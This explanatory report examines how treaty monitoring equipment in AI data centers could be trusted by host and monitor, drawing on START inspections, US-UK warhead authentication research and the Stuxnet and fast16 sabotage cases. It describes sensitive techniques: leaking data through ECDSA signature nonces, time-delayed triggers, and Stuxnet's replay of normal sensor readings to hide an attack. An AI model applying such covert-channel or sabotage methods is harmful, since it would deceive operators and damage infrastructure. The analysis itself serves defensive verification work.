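START also involved permanent equipment, which is closer to what researchers propose for data centers. American inspectors began monitoring the gates at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd, Ukraine, in January 1995, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that took over the work. Monitoring ended at Pavlograd that May but continued at Votkinsk.

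The State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal* lists the equipment each side could install: television cameras on masts, infrared beams to measure passing vehicles, sensors on the gates, computers, video recorders, satellite links, and a back-up generator with its own fuel tank. The host supplied the scales for weighing trucks.

Much of this equipment was tolerable because it monitored only the plant's exits and perimeter, and the sides had to agree on the cameras' fixed field of view. The rules for Soviet inspectors also provided for sending monitoring data home unencrypted, so the Americans could read it. The American equipment list includes devices for authenticating data, which can let a monitor detect alterations without hiding the contents from the host. A camera outside a data center would fit this precedent well, but a network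 tap would go beyond it because it handles the host's own data.

Heavy equipment arrived by cargo plane, under rules in the State Department's *Procedures for Delivering and Examining Equipment and Supplies Transported by Inspection Airplanes*. The monitor sent a detailed inventory at least ten days ahead. The host could choose to examine the cargo at the point of entry, at an airport near the plant or at the plant itself, and it checked each container against the lists. The cargo stayed in joint custody until both sides had signed a joint inventory. If the examination took place at an airport, both sides sealed the repacked cargo and checked the seals together on arrival. The inspectors could watch every transfer between vehicles.

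These rules would have closed the gap in custody that the KGB probably used to tamper with the typewriters. The monitor still had to rely to some extent on the host's storage rooms and vehicles, but the host could not open a crate there without breaking a seal.

The host could still object to equipment after it was running. If an escort concluded during installation, operation or maintenance that an item could do something unconnected with monitoring, the host could impound it and the inspectors had to stop using it. This is probably the most useful rule in the treaty for a host worried about a delayed trigger. It is also a serious weakness for the monitor, because a host with something to hide could object to a camera at a convenient moment and argue about it for weeks.

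### Satellite receivers from the host

START reversed the usual arrangement for one instrument, the satellite navigation receiver. The host provided it, and inspectors used it when they needed to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. The State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gives the procedure.

The first inspection team to arrive at an airport could bring two receivers of its own. The two sides used these and two of the host's receivers to fix the coordinates of four reference points nearby. Later teams could test the host's receivers at two of these points, one chosen by the escort and one by the team leader. A receiver passed if its reading was within 12 seconds of the point's latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres north to south. The team leader then sealed two working receivers in a case, the escort carried the case to the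 silo, and an inspector took the reading there.

A host that supplies the receiver has no reason to fear a foreign implant near its missiles, but the monitoring side then risks a false reading. All four reference points were within 20 kilometres of the airport, so a dishonest host might have built a receiver that was accurate there and wrong at a distant silo. If inspectors found the seal broken, they could only note it in their report and carry on. The United States and the Soviet Union evidently thought this good enough for a rough check on location, which inspectors could compare with maps and what they saw around them. The same arrangement would be a poor choice for a sensor whose readings were the main evidence of compliance.

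### What escorts did

Escorts stayed with START inspectors from the time their plane landed until they left. Inspectors living at a missile plant had somewhat more freedom, but the driver of any car the host lent them counted as an escort.

Escorts also operated much of the equipment. Inspectors could check a picture through the viewfinder, but the escort pressed the button. The escort positioned the neutron detector and took the readings while the inspectors who had brought it watched. Inspectors therefore had little opportunity to point an instrument at something else or activate a hidden function by hand.

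The test-ban protocol gave the monitor's staff more control. They ran their own recording stations, and before a test the host's staff could generally enter only with the team leader's agreement. Two of the host's staff could enter for the final preparations. Whenever the monitor's staff were away, the door carried seals from both sides.

Escorts can prevent a person from misusing a device, but they can do little about a payload that triggers automatically. A device in a data center would also run for years with no escort present.

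### The end of New START inspections

New START kept joint custody of equipment stored at the airport, and its *Annex on Inspection Activities* provided for containers with the inspectors' own locks and seals. Inspectors could travel within the country only at the escort's discretion. The treaty did not continue the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk, which had ended with START.

New START came into force on 5 February 2011, and the two governments agreed to extend it on 3 February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Both sides had paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia barred inspectors from its sites in August 2022, citing sanctions and travel restrictions, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Its stated reasons concerned the wider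 conflict, not the equipment inspectors brought with them.

New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry ended the last rules that let American and Russian inspectors take instruments onto each other's missile bases.

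## How nuclear laboratories tried to make one device trusted by two rivals

START gave the host country five days to examine the inspectors' neutron detectors, which did little more than count neutrons. American and British nuclear laboratories have spent decades on a harder task, developing an instrument that could confirm that a sealed container holds a real nuclear warhead. The instrument has to measure secret details of the warhead's design but show the inspector only whether the warhead passed. Some devices in a data center, such as network taps, would have to do something similar.

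The laboratories relied on an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps sensitive data inside the instrument. Sandia developed one such instrument, TRADS, in 1999, according to a joint US–UK report from NNSA (2017), the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Its computer, housed in a steel enclosure designed to reveal tampering, works out which isotopes a plutonium component contains and a minimum mass for one of them, but reports only whether the item matches the host's declaration.

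An information barrier protects the host's secrets by hiding the measurement data from the inspector. An inspector who sees only a green light can't tell whether the instrument measured the warhead at all. The host may also have built in a hidden switch that turns the light green on command. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, say that authentication is necessary because of the barrier, which also makes the instrument substantially harder to build.

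### Who has the device last

In slides for a 2012 conference, MacArthur and colleagues reduced the problem to the question "Who gets it last?" Traditionally, the party that builds an instrument also has it last. In most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectors design, build and check the equipment, and the host then gets a chance to certify it. In some American prototypes for measuring warheads, the host instead built and certified the instrument, and the monitor got a chance to authenticate it, often under tight constraints.

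MacArthur and colleagues proposed six steps that would let both sides gain confidence at once:

1. **Joint development.** The two sides design the instrument together, share as much of the building and testing as they can, and each keep an identical reference copy.
2. **Host certification.** The host examines several finished copies and satisfies itself that each is safe to use.
3. **Random selection.** The monitor picks one copy for use and one or more to take home. Any others go into storage under both sides' seals, as spares.
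4. **Off-site examination.** The monitor examines the copy it took home in its own laboratory, where it can run any test it likes, including a destructive teardown.
5. **Functional testing.** Both sides test the selected copy together at the host's facility.
6. **Use.** The selected copy makes the measurement.

The host is the last to examine the working copy in private, but the monitor gets unlimited private access to a second copy. Suppose the host has five copies and rigs two. The monitor picks one to use and another to take apart in its laboratory. The host succeeds only if a rigged copy goes into use and a clean one goes to the laboratory, which has a probability of 2/5 × 3/4, or 30%. The chance that a rigged copy goes to the laboratory is 40%. Rigging all five would guarantee that a rigged copy goes into use, but also that another goes to the laboratory.

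This draw protects the monitor from the host. A data center operator who fears sabotage needs protection from the monitor, and in the 2012 procedure that has to come from the first two steps, in which the host helps design the instrument and examines every copy. But the host can't tear down the copy it is about to install, so it would want its own draw, in which it takes apart some randomly chosen units before certifying the rest. The 1990 test-ban protocol came closer to this, since the host chose which set to use and examined the other. An agreement could include both draws if there are enough identical units.

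Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful tool for authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warned in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (2010) against treating it as a panacea. Random selection does not itself detect tampering, but it lets the monitor examine a copy of the equipment in its own laboratory, where there is time to reverse-engineer the hardware and software completely, instead of during a short visit to the host's site. It also makes custody harder, because the result is valid only if the two copies remain the same after the selection. The monitor has to keep track of one copy inside the host's facility and another on its way home, perhaps from a site many miles from the border.

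Smaller units are easier to transport. The 2010 paper describes a neutron detector made of six slabs, so that the monitor could take home one slab instead of a large and expensive instrument. However, modules that are too small are easy to lose track of. A power meter the size of a paperback is probably about right, though a data center might need a thousand of them.

Functional testing is hard for instruments that measure warheads because a realistic test object contains several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The host owns the material and controls the room, so it would probably know which object was in the instrument. A power meter is far easier to test, since either side could bring a known electrical load. But neither test would reveal a hidden switch. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) adds that the test would work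 if the saboteur had to supply the trigger signal, which a saboteur is unlikely to do.

### No black boxes and no secret keys

Under the 2012 procedure, either side can forbid "black boxes" in the design, meaning any mechanical, electrical or procedural elements that it does not fully understand. The documentation must be detailed enough for an independent party to build a copy. If the monitor supplied a sealed module and explained only its purpose, the host's certification would cover everything except the part most likely to contain a payload.

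Geelhood and colleagues wanted designers to disable unused ports, remove unused memory and, if possible, do without an operating system, since a general-purpose one is too complicated to check. They also warned that software without available source code may save a little money at purchase but cost a great deal to reverse-engineer. Kouzes and Fuller suggested that an older processor might be better than a newer one with many unneeded features.

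*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) presents a radiation detector built around the 6502, a 1970s processor best known from early home computers. The detector stored sensitive information only on punched cards. The reasoning is that nobody designing the chip in the 1970s would have thought to hide a switch in it for cheating on a future warhead inspection. This is a good argument for trusting the original design, but someone could still alter an old chip today or sell a counterfeit. An old processor would also be far too slow for a network tap on an AI cluster, though it could probably run a power meter.

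The 2012 slides also rule out secret keys for either side. They list this under transparency without explaining why, but presumably the concern is that if a device encrypts its messages with a key that only the monitor has, the host can't read what is leaving its building. The two sides could agree to send readings unencrypted and use the key only to sign them. A digital signature is a string of numbers that proves who produced a message and that nobody has changed it. The host can check the signature with a public key, but even a valid signature can carry hidden data.

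Take ECDSA, a common signature method. For each message the device picks a fresh secret number *k*, which should be random. It then publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *q*.

Here *z* is a fingerprint of the message, *d* is the device's private key and *q* is a fixed public number. Anyone who knows *d* can rearrange the equation and recover *k*. If the monitor kept a copy of the private key, a hidden program could set *k* to a piece of stolen data, encrypted so that it looks random. With the usual 256-bit version, each signature could carry nearly 256 bits. The imaginary power meter needed 64 minutes to leak an encryption key through the noise in its readings. If it signed each reading this way, it could leak the key in a minute or two, and every signature would be valid. Some other signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, so they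 could not carry hidden data this way.

A total ban on secret keys suits an instrument that inspectors use in person, but not a sensor that runs unattended for years, because without a key the monitor can't be sure that the readings come from the sensor. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia system that does use secret keys. Its sensors, which might be door switches, motion detectors or cameras, sign all data at the source and number each message. Each sensor sits in an enclosure that destroys its private key if it detects tampering. A host that opened one to look for an implant would disable it, so the host could freely examine only spare units. Data center devices would probably need keys of this kind, and a host that accepted them would have to know exactly how the devices generate their keys and signatures.

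### Checking the design one stage at a time

A host usually can't work out everything a finished circuit board might do by looking at it. In his other 2019 paper, Brotz proposed following the device through its development and checking each stage against the one before. The process starts with a list of requirements that both sides have agreed on. If the list is complete, any function not on it is forbidden.

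For the circuit board in a power meter, the checks would go roughly like this:

1. Compare the circuit diagram with the requirements. A relay that can cut the power has no place in a meter that only measures, so the diagram fails if it has one.
2. Compare the netlist, a machine-readable list of every connection, with the approved diagram.
3. Compare the physical layout of the board with the approved netlist.
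4. Compare the manufactured board, with its components fitted, with the approved layout.

The meter's software goes through a parallel series of stages, from requirements to source code to the compiled program that the processor runs. Once the parties trust the output of one stage, they use it as the reference for the next.

Brotz distinguishes two kinds of comparison. An exact comparison checks whether two things are identical. If the parties already trust a compiled program, they can compare its hash with the hash of the copy in the meter, and a single changed bit will give a different result. A functional comparison checks whether two different things, such as a circuit diagram and a netlist, do the same job. This is much harder and leaves some doubt even when everything appears to match. Brotz says that many of the tools needed are still research projects or do not exist.

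He suggests testing such a tool on honest and altered designs, and scoring it on the share of honest designs it accepts and the share of altered designs it rejects. One organisation could make the alterations and another look for them without knowing which designs were clean. Both scores matter to a treaty, since a tool that rejected one honest meter in ten would lead to a hundred false accusations from a shipment of a thousand honest ones.

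The method's main advantage over comparing a suspect unit with a clean one is that it can expose a backdoor in the original design. But it can check only the parts whose full design is documented. If the meter contains a commercial processor, the parties may have the manufacturer's data sheet but not the full design. They could then only buy the same processor anonymously and compare the two, much as Kouzes and Fuller suggest buying commercial software anonymously. This would reveal whether someone had altered the meter's processor, but not a flaw that the manufacturer puts in all its processors.

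*Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) describes a first test of such a checklist on a fairly simple handheld radiation detector. Two American national laboratories, Argonne and Pacific Northwest, began with non-destructive tests of the detector's hardware and software to establish a baseline for comparing other copies in the field. They left more intrusive tests for later.

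### Trials among allies

The laboratories gained most of their practical experience in exercises between the United States and Britain, which began working together on verification in 2000. NNSA reports that a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange nuclear weapons secrets, so they could try methods on real warheads without causing a security breach if a method failed. The trials were therefore unusually realistic technically, but the political conditions were rather artificial because neither country had much reason to fear that the other would sabotage its equipment.

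Even so, the participants found it hard to cooperate. In 2002 Britain rehearsed a foreign visit to Burghfield, where it assembles and dismantles warheads. Minor issues in the negotiations grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams reached compromises. At a workshop in 2009, experts discovered that "authentication" meant different things to different communities. After a large dismantlement exercise in 2010 and 2011, they met again and concluded that designers should consider both sides' needs from the start. The two countries then began to jointly develop a radiation monitor for doorways and gates that would go through certification and authentication at the same time.

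The United States and Russia had also explored joint development through AVNG, a Russian-built instrument. MacArthur and colleagues considered AVNG only a partial demonstration of the method. A related project explored some of the issues but was not truly joint. Nobody had yet taken a device through all six steps with a real adversary.

Norway and Sweden joined the American and British work in 2015, in a partnership known as the Quad. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes the partnership's first exercise, a role-playing simulation in the field. In 2022 the four countries held a Data Authentication Demonstration at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. As its name suggests, the demonstration dealt with the monitor's need to know that the data are genuine, so it is at best indirect evidence that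 a host could trust the equipment. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, list it among several field demonstrations and conclude that, despite this work, authentication "remains an open problem in arms control".

The Quad later held an exercise with about 40 participants at a disused facility at Sandia. According to Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024), this exercise introduced continuous monitoring of a site, whereas earlier ones had concentrated on individual inspections. Continuous monitoring is closer to what a data center would need, because the equipment stays in place after the inspectors have gone.

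Vavrek and colleagues also ran their own laboratory trial, one of the few to target triggers directly. They assumed that a host with a state's resources could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace. The monitor therefore tests the instrument before handing it over and again after getting it back, rather than relying on custody. Both tests use the same long, secret sequence of randomly chosen settings, including unusual ones, and an instrument that has not been tampered with should respond the same way each time.

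Radioactive decay is random, so two measurements will differ even without tampering. The researchers therefore compared them statistically. Their detector sorted gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels. For each channel, they squared the difference between the first and second counts and divided it by the sum of the two counts, then averaged the results over all the channels. An average near 1 means the difference is about what chance would produce, and a much larger one suggests tampering. For instance, counts of 400 and 440 in one channel give 1,600/840, or about 1.9, which could easily be chance. Counts of 10,000 and 11,000 give about 48, so longer measurements make the same 10% change much easier to detect.

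One of their two simulated attacks used a date as its trigger. Malicious code duplicated 10% of the gamma rays during the hour in which the host expected the official measurement, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its material would look complete. The code altered a software library used by the monitor's analysis program but not the program itself, so a hash of the program would have matched. But the clock was one of the settings in the secret sequence. When the monitor's test set the clock to a time within that hour, the code started duplicating gamma rays, which revealed the attack.

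The method detected both attacks. A host could adapt it to look for hidden functions in the monitor's equipment, for instance by moving a power meter's clock forward several years and watching how the meter behaves. It would still miss any trigger that the sequence did not include, such as a long numerical code. Using it to look for a destructive payload would also be risky, unless the test took place at a site that could withstand the payload.

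### What tearing down a sample can catch

Suppose a monitor delivers 1,000 identical meters and the host tears down 50 of them, chosen at random. Its chance of finding sabotage depends on how many the saboteur altered. If *N* is the number of meters delivered, *k* the number altered and *n* the number torn down, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all the meters the host opens are clean. With one altered meter, the chance of catching it is simply 50 in 1,000, or 5%. With ten, all of them have to end up among the 950 that nobody opens. The probability of that is 950/1000 × 949/999 × 948/998 and so on for ten terms, which comes to about 60%, so the host has a 40% chance of catching at least one.

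These figures assume that the host recognises every altered meter it takes apart. That seems optimistic, since an inspector examined some of the Americans' typewriters in Moscow in 1978 and missed the implants. The table shows what happens if the host recognises only half. The result depends on whether the misses are independent, as when a tired technician overlooks an implant on one X-ray but spots one on the next, or whether the host's methods detect either every implant of that kind or none.

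| Altered meters out of 1,000 | Host recognises every one | Host recognises half, independently | Even odds that host's methods work at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | over 99% | 93% | 50% |

Sampling is therefore a good deterrent to mass sabotage, as long as the host's methods can detect the implant. If a state altered a hundred meters to shut down a whole data center, the host's laboratory would almost certainly take apart at least one of them and find the evidence. Sampling does little against a single altered meter. To have a 90% chance of catching one altered meter in a thousand, the host would have to destroy 900. If ten in a thousand were altered, destroying about 260 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one.

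The danger from a single altered meter depends on what it is designed to do. If the saboteur wants to spy on one particular rack, the host can make this very difficult by also assigning the meters to racks at random. The altered meter then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being installed in that rack. But a meter meant to start a fire could do so in almost any rack.

Finding no tampering in a sample also doesn't rule out changes made afterwards. The meters are in the host's own building, so it can keep the monitor's staff away from them. But technicians will need to repair some meters, and the monitor may want to update the software. Kouzes and Fuller call for a new check after any repair or upgrade. They suggest drawing the replacement at random from the spares and drawing another spare for private examination. This works best if the parties buy all the spares at the beginning. If the monitor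 later sent four replacements, one of them altered, the host would have to destroy one of the four to get a 25% chance of finding the altered one.

MacArthur and colleagues warned in 2012 that random selection could become cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understood well how it would work in practice. In *Authentication Procedures* (2001), Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues drew a general curve in which cost rises ever faster as confidence grows, and confidence never reaches 100%. They were describing the monitor's confidence, but the same must be true of the host's, even though the host requires total confidence according to the 2012 paper. In practice, a host would have to accept less than that, or limit what a bad meter could do if one got through.

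### Leaks or sabotage

Certification is supposed to protect the host, but its developers were thinking mostly about secrets. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues defined it in 2001 as the process by which a host assures itself that a system "will not divulge any classified information". They added that it includes whatever else the host requires before allowing the system to operate in its facility, but did not elaborate. Later definitions cover safety more explicitly. Under NNSA's 2017 definition, the equipment must meet safety and security requirements as well as keep secrets, and Vavrek and colleagues put safety hazards around nuclear weapons first.

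Safety here seems to mean mainly preventing accidents. A nuclear weapons plant would be strict about any new electrical equipment because a stray spark or an unexpected radio signal near high explosives could be dangerous. But safety reviewers normally check whether equipment could fail dangerously, and a saboteur's device may be safe until someone triggers it. MacArthur and colleagues list 14 design principles for a system that both sides can trust. One is that the system should fail in ways that do not release sensitive information, but none is that it should fail without damaging anything.

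In the arrangement that Kouzes and Fuller considered most likely for sensitive items, the host builds the equipment. Russia, for example, was to build the instruments that American inspectors would use at Mayak, a store for plutonium from dismantled weapons. A host that builds a device itself has little reason to think the monitor has put a bomb in it, so the researchers concentrated on the monitor's fear of a hidden switch. MacArthur and colleagues also assumed that both sides were committed to the agreement, and their paper did not cover the case where one side was not. They expected reciprocity to help, since each side would take its turn as host and as monitor. Reciprocity might restrain two countries that both have large data centers, but it would do so less in a crisis where one of them expected the agreement to collapse anyway.

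Work on computer security has a similar emphasis. *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) drew on an international standard for evaluating information technology. That standard aims to keep data confidential, accurate and available, and a power meter could meet all three requirements and still have something dangerous in its casing.

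Much of the laboratories' method would also work against sabotage. Geelhood and colleagues wanted enclosures to block signals in both directions, to keep secrets in and remote commands out. The shielding was meant to stop a host from operating a hidden switch, but it would also stop a monitor from triggering a payload by radio. Brotz's rule against additional functions would exclude a hidden relay as well as a hidden transmitter. The rule would be less useful against an explosive, which needn't appear in the circuit diagram, the netlist or the source code. To catch one, the host would have to extend the agreed description to every material in the device, including the casing and battery, and check them as carefully as the electronics.

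## Stuxnet and the sabotage of Iran's industrial equipment

The nuclear laboratories' procedures mostly guard against something hidden in a device before it arrives. At Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, saboteurs instead went after industrial controllers that Iran had already bought and installed. They used malicious software, known as Stuxnet, to try to break the plant's centrifuges while operators in the control room saw normal readings.

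The evidence for sabotage in Iran varies widely in quality. Stuxnet's workings are documented because outside specialists have taken its code apart. The evidence for who made it is weaker and comes from reporting. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner 2013) cites a 2012 New York Times story in which American officials described the operation. Some of Iran's claims about booby-trapped purchases have no public evidence behind them.

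### A plant that expected breakdowns

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old European design that the Pakistani trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, explains that Iran coped by building new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke. Iran connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and divided each cascade into 15 stages.

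Iran also built an unusual protection system. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves closed to isolate it while its neighbours kept running. If too many centrifuges in one stage were isolated, the gas pressure rose, and another valve let the excess escape. The plant could not have kept running without this system, but anyone who took control of it could operate the valves. The first known version of Stuxnet attacked this system.

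### Getting into an isolated plant

Natanz's control systems had no internet connection. But industrial controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, using the manufacturer's software, in this case Siemens's. Stuxnet infected those computers and spread between them on removable drives and in the engineers' project files. Later versions could also spread by themselves across a local network.

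The *Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the American antivirus company Symantec, traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, using the record that each copy of Stuxnet kept of the computers it had passed through. In one case, the first infection came only 12 hours after the attackers finished building the program.

Langner argues that contractors, who had legitimate access to Natanz but much weaker security of their own, unknowingly carried Stuxnet into the plant. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, cites press reports that Dutch intelligence bribed maintenance engineers to bring in the earliest version on a USB device. These accounts could both be true, since the attackers may have lost the engineers' help and needed a version that could spread into the plant without it.

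Keeping monitoring devices off the internet, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would leave a similar gap, because technicians still have to repair the devices and update their software. A technician who plugs the same laptop into every sensor in a data center can carry an infection from one sensor to another, and out of the building. By September 2010 Stuxnet was on about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran, though it was harmless to most.

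### Choosing the target and the moment

Stuxnet spread so widely that it needed a way to avoid disrupting other factories. The early version checked the labels that engineers had given to valves and sensors. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, shows that these labels had to match the numbering used at Natanz, with the right number of centrifuges in each of the 15 stages. A later version checked for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set a motor's speed) from one Finnish and one Iranian manufacturer.

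After finding the right equipment, Stuxnet waited before attacking. The later version monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running as expected. The early one waited until a cascade had been operating for more than 35 days, or until the combined operating time of all the cascades exceeded 297 days. A week-long acceptance test would have found nothing wrong. Moving a clock forward, as Vavrek and colleagues did to expose a date trigger, would not have been enough either, because Stuxnet checked for evidence of real operation. The testers would have needed to simulate a working enrichment plant for weeks.

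The trigger was inside the plant, so the attackers didn't have to send a signal, and shielding the controllers against radio would have made no difference. The internal trigger also meant that the attackers couldn't call off the sabotage. According to Langner, they had no means of switching off the code on infected controllers, and it kept running after Iran cut the link to their servers in August 2010. A state that hid something similar in a monitoring device while relations were bad might have no way to withdraw it when they improved, except by confessing.

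This careful targeting also made Stuxnet fragile. Langner writes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the early attack useless. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that one part of the plant may have escaped the attack because Iran had bought frequency converters from several suppliers. Stuxnet would have stayed dormant if too few of the converters there were of the two makes it checked for.

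In a data center, this is a reason for the host to tell the monitor as little as possible about the equipment around the sensors. Random selection requires the sensors to be identical, but the host can vary everything else. This would only partly protect the host. Langner believes that Stuxnet's creators must have tested it on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, but a monitor that builds a sensor already has as many test copies as it wants. An explosive in the casing also would not need to identify the equipment around it.

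### Pressure, then speed

The early version of Stuxnet, in circulation by November 2007, closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not get out. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes it as targeting six of the 18 cascades in a module, one of the plant's large blocks of centrifuges. Rising pressure increases the amount of gas in each centrifuge and the stress on its rotor, the spinning tube. At high enough pressure, the gas turns solid.

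Stuxnet seems to have stopped before the gas in the centrifuges solidified. Langner says solidified gas could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early so that the failures would look like more of the IR-1's usual trouble. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether the attack worked, but they take the later change of method as a hint that it fell short.

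From 2009, a new version of Stuxnet attacked the motors by changing their speed. It commanded them to run at 1,410 hertz, or 84,600 revolutions a minute, for 15 minutes, when their normal speed was about a quarter lower. Roughly 27 days later, it commanded them to slow almost to a standstill over 50 minutes and then return to normal speed. After another 27 days, the sequence began again.

At 1,410 hertz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at 443 metres a second, and the aluminium tube can withstand only about 440 to 450. But Albright and colleagues calculated that the motors might not reach 1,410 hertz in the attack's 15 minutes, because at the rate of acceleration in the code they would gain only about 317 hertz. That would have taken them to 1,324 hertz from 1,007, where Iran often ran its centrifuges, or to 1,381 from the nominal 1,064. A rotor might still have shaken apart on the way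 by passing through a resonance, where vibration builds up. In the slow phase, the motors might have lost less than 200 hertz before the attack ended. So even with the code, nobody can work out how many centrifuges it should have broken.

### Normal readings during an attack

To hide the pressure attack, Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings. While the attack ran, it replayed them in a loop to the controller's own program, which passed them on to the control room. The staff and the alarms both relied on these false readings.

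Specialists disagree about how Stuxnet hid the speed attack. Symantec reported that it stored normal motor frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet and says that only the pressure attack used a recording. In his account, the speed attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the figures in its memory stopped updating. The screens would have kept showing the last normal speed, which looked right because the speed hardly ever changed in normal operation.

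The operators would have been misled either way, because their screens showed the speed reported by the controller, not one measured at the motors. Langner points out that staff in the hall could probably have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protectors.

Stuxnet also hid from engineers who looked for it. If they used an infected computer to read the program in a controller, it showed them a clean copy. A host inspecting the software in a treaty sensor would face the same problem if it used the monitor's laptop or relied on the sensor to report its own contents. The host would do better to read the memory chip directly with its own equipment.

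False readings can also let a simple sensor do more damage. If the data center saved money by using a clamp-on power meter's readings to control its cooling or circuit breakers, a false reading could overheat the servers or shut them down. The host can avoid this by keeping its own instruments and never letting treaty devices feed its control systems.

*Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, a Washington Post story by Warrick, describes how IAEA cameras at the doors of the Natanz plant filmed workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment. The cameras didn't depend on the plant's controllers, so Stuxnet could not falsify their footage.

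### About a thousand centrifuges

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. It comes mainly from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank led by Albright, and relies on the inspectors' quarterly reports. In November 2009 Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed. By the next report, in February 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one module, and those 11 had held 1,804 centrifuges. Diplomats who had seen the agency's files told Warrick that Iran removed 900 to 1,000 broken machines from the plant over a few months.

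IR-1s broke often even without sabotage. Officials close to the agency told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year, or about 430 in six months at a plant of that size. The recorded losses were roughly double that. Either sabotage or a bad batch of components could have caused the excess, and the inspectors who examined the broken machines could not tell why they had failed. Iran told them that the machines had stood idle and needed refurbishing.

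In 2010, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage but could not confirm that Natanz used the frequency converters Stuxnet looked for. A year later, the Institute for Science and International Security wrote without qualification that the malware had led to the destruction of about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges, but the head of its atomic energy organisation said that Iran had prevented any harm.

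*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the attack may have helped Iran on balance. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, when the damage should have been at its worst. Iran could replace its losses quickly because, by Langner's count, it had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010. Langner nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet delayed the programme by two years, partly by making Iran's engineers doubt their competence.

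Stuxnet probably broke hundreds of centrifuges, but the figure of 1,000 is an estimate of how many Iran replaced, not how many Stuxnet destroyed. A data center host could face the same uncertainty, because parts in large computer installations fail all the time. A saboteur who only raised the failure rate might leave the host with higher bills and no evidence of sabotage to show an inspector.

### fast16 and software that got the sums wrong

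In April 2026, Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, two researchers at the security company SentinelOne, revealed what seems to be a sabotage program older than Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* describes a Windows program with most of its logic in encrypted code. The researchers followed a file path left inside it to a second component, fast16.sys, whose name also appeared in a leak of NSA hacking tools.

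The fast16 program altered specialised engineering software as the computer loaded it, which made precise calculations come out wrong but did not break machines. It also spread to other computers on the same network. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), said that the attackers wanted "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". An engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's machine would get the same wrong answer and probably stop worrying. The Americans in Moscow needed a typewriter they knew was clean for comparison, and fast16 would have left its victims without a clean computer to use in the same way.

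Symantec's *Fast16* confirms that the targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that simulate physical events. Iranian scientists had publicly acknowledged using LS-DYNA, and an independent analysis, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), considers an Iranian target plausible. Schneier writes in *Fast16 Malware* (2026) that the software was probably American and that it was used against Iran.

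The fast16 code is documented, but its use against Iran is an inference. Antiy reports that SentinelOne's list of likely targets also included PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings, and MOHID, a Portuguese program for modelling water. These fit an Iranian target less well, and PKPM's main users are in China. The name fast16 appears in the NSA leak, which suggests that the agency knew about the code but does not show that the agency wrote it.

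Antiy accepts the technical work in SentinelOne's report but disputes its dating. Paganini's *Fast16* quotes the report's conclusion that the software "predates Stuxnet by at least five years". Antiy objects that those years are counted back from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, not from its first use. It also accuses the United States of publicising the find as psychological warfare in the Middle East.

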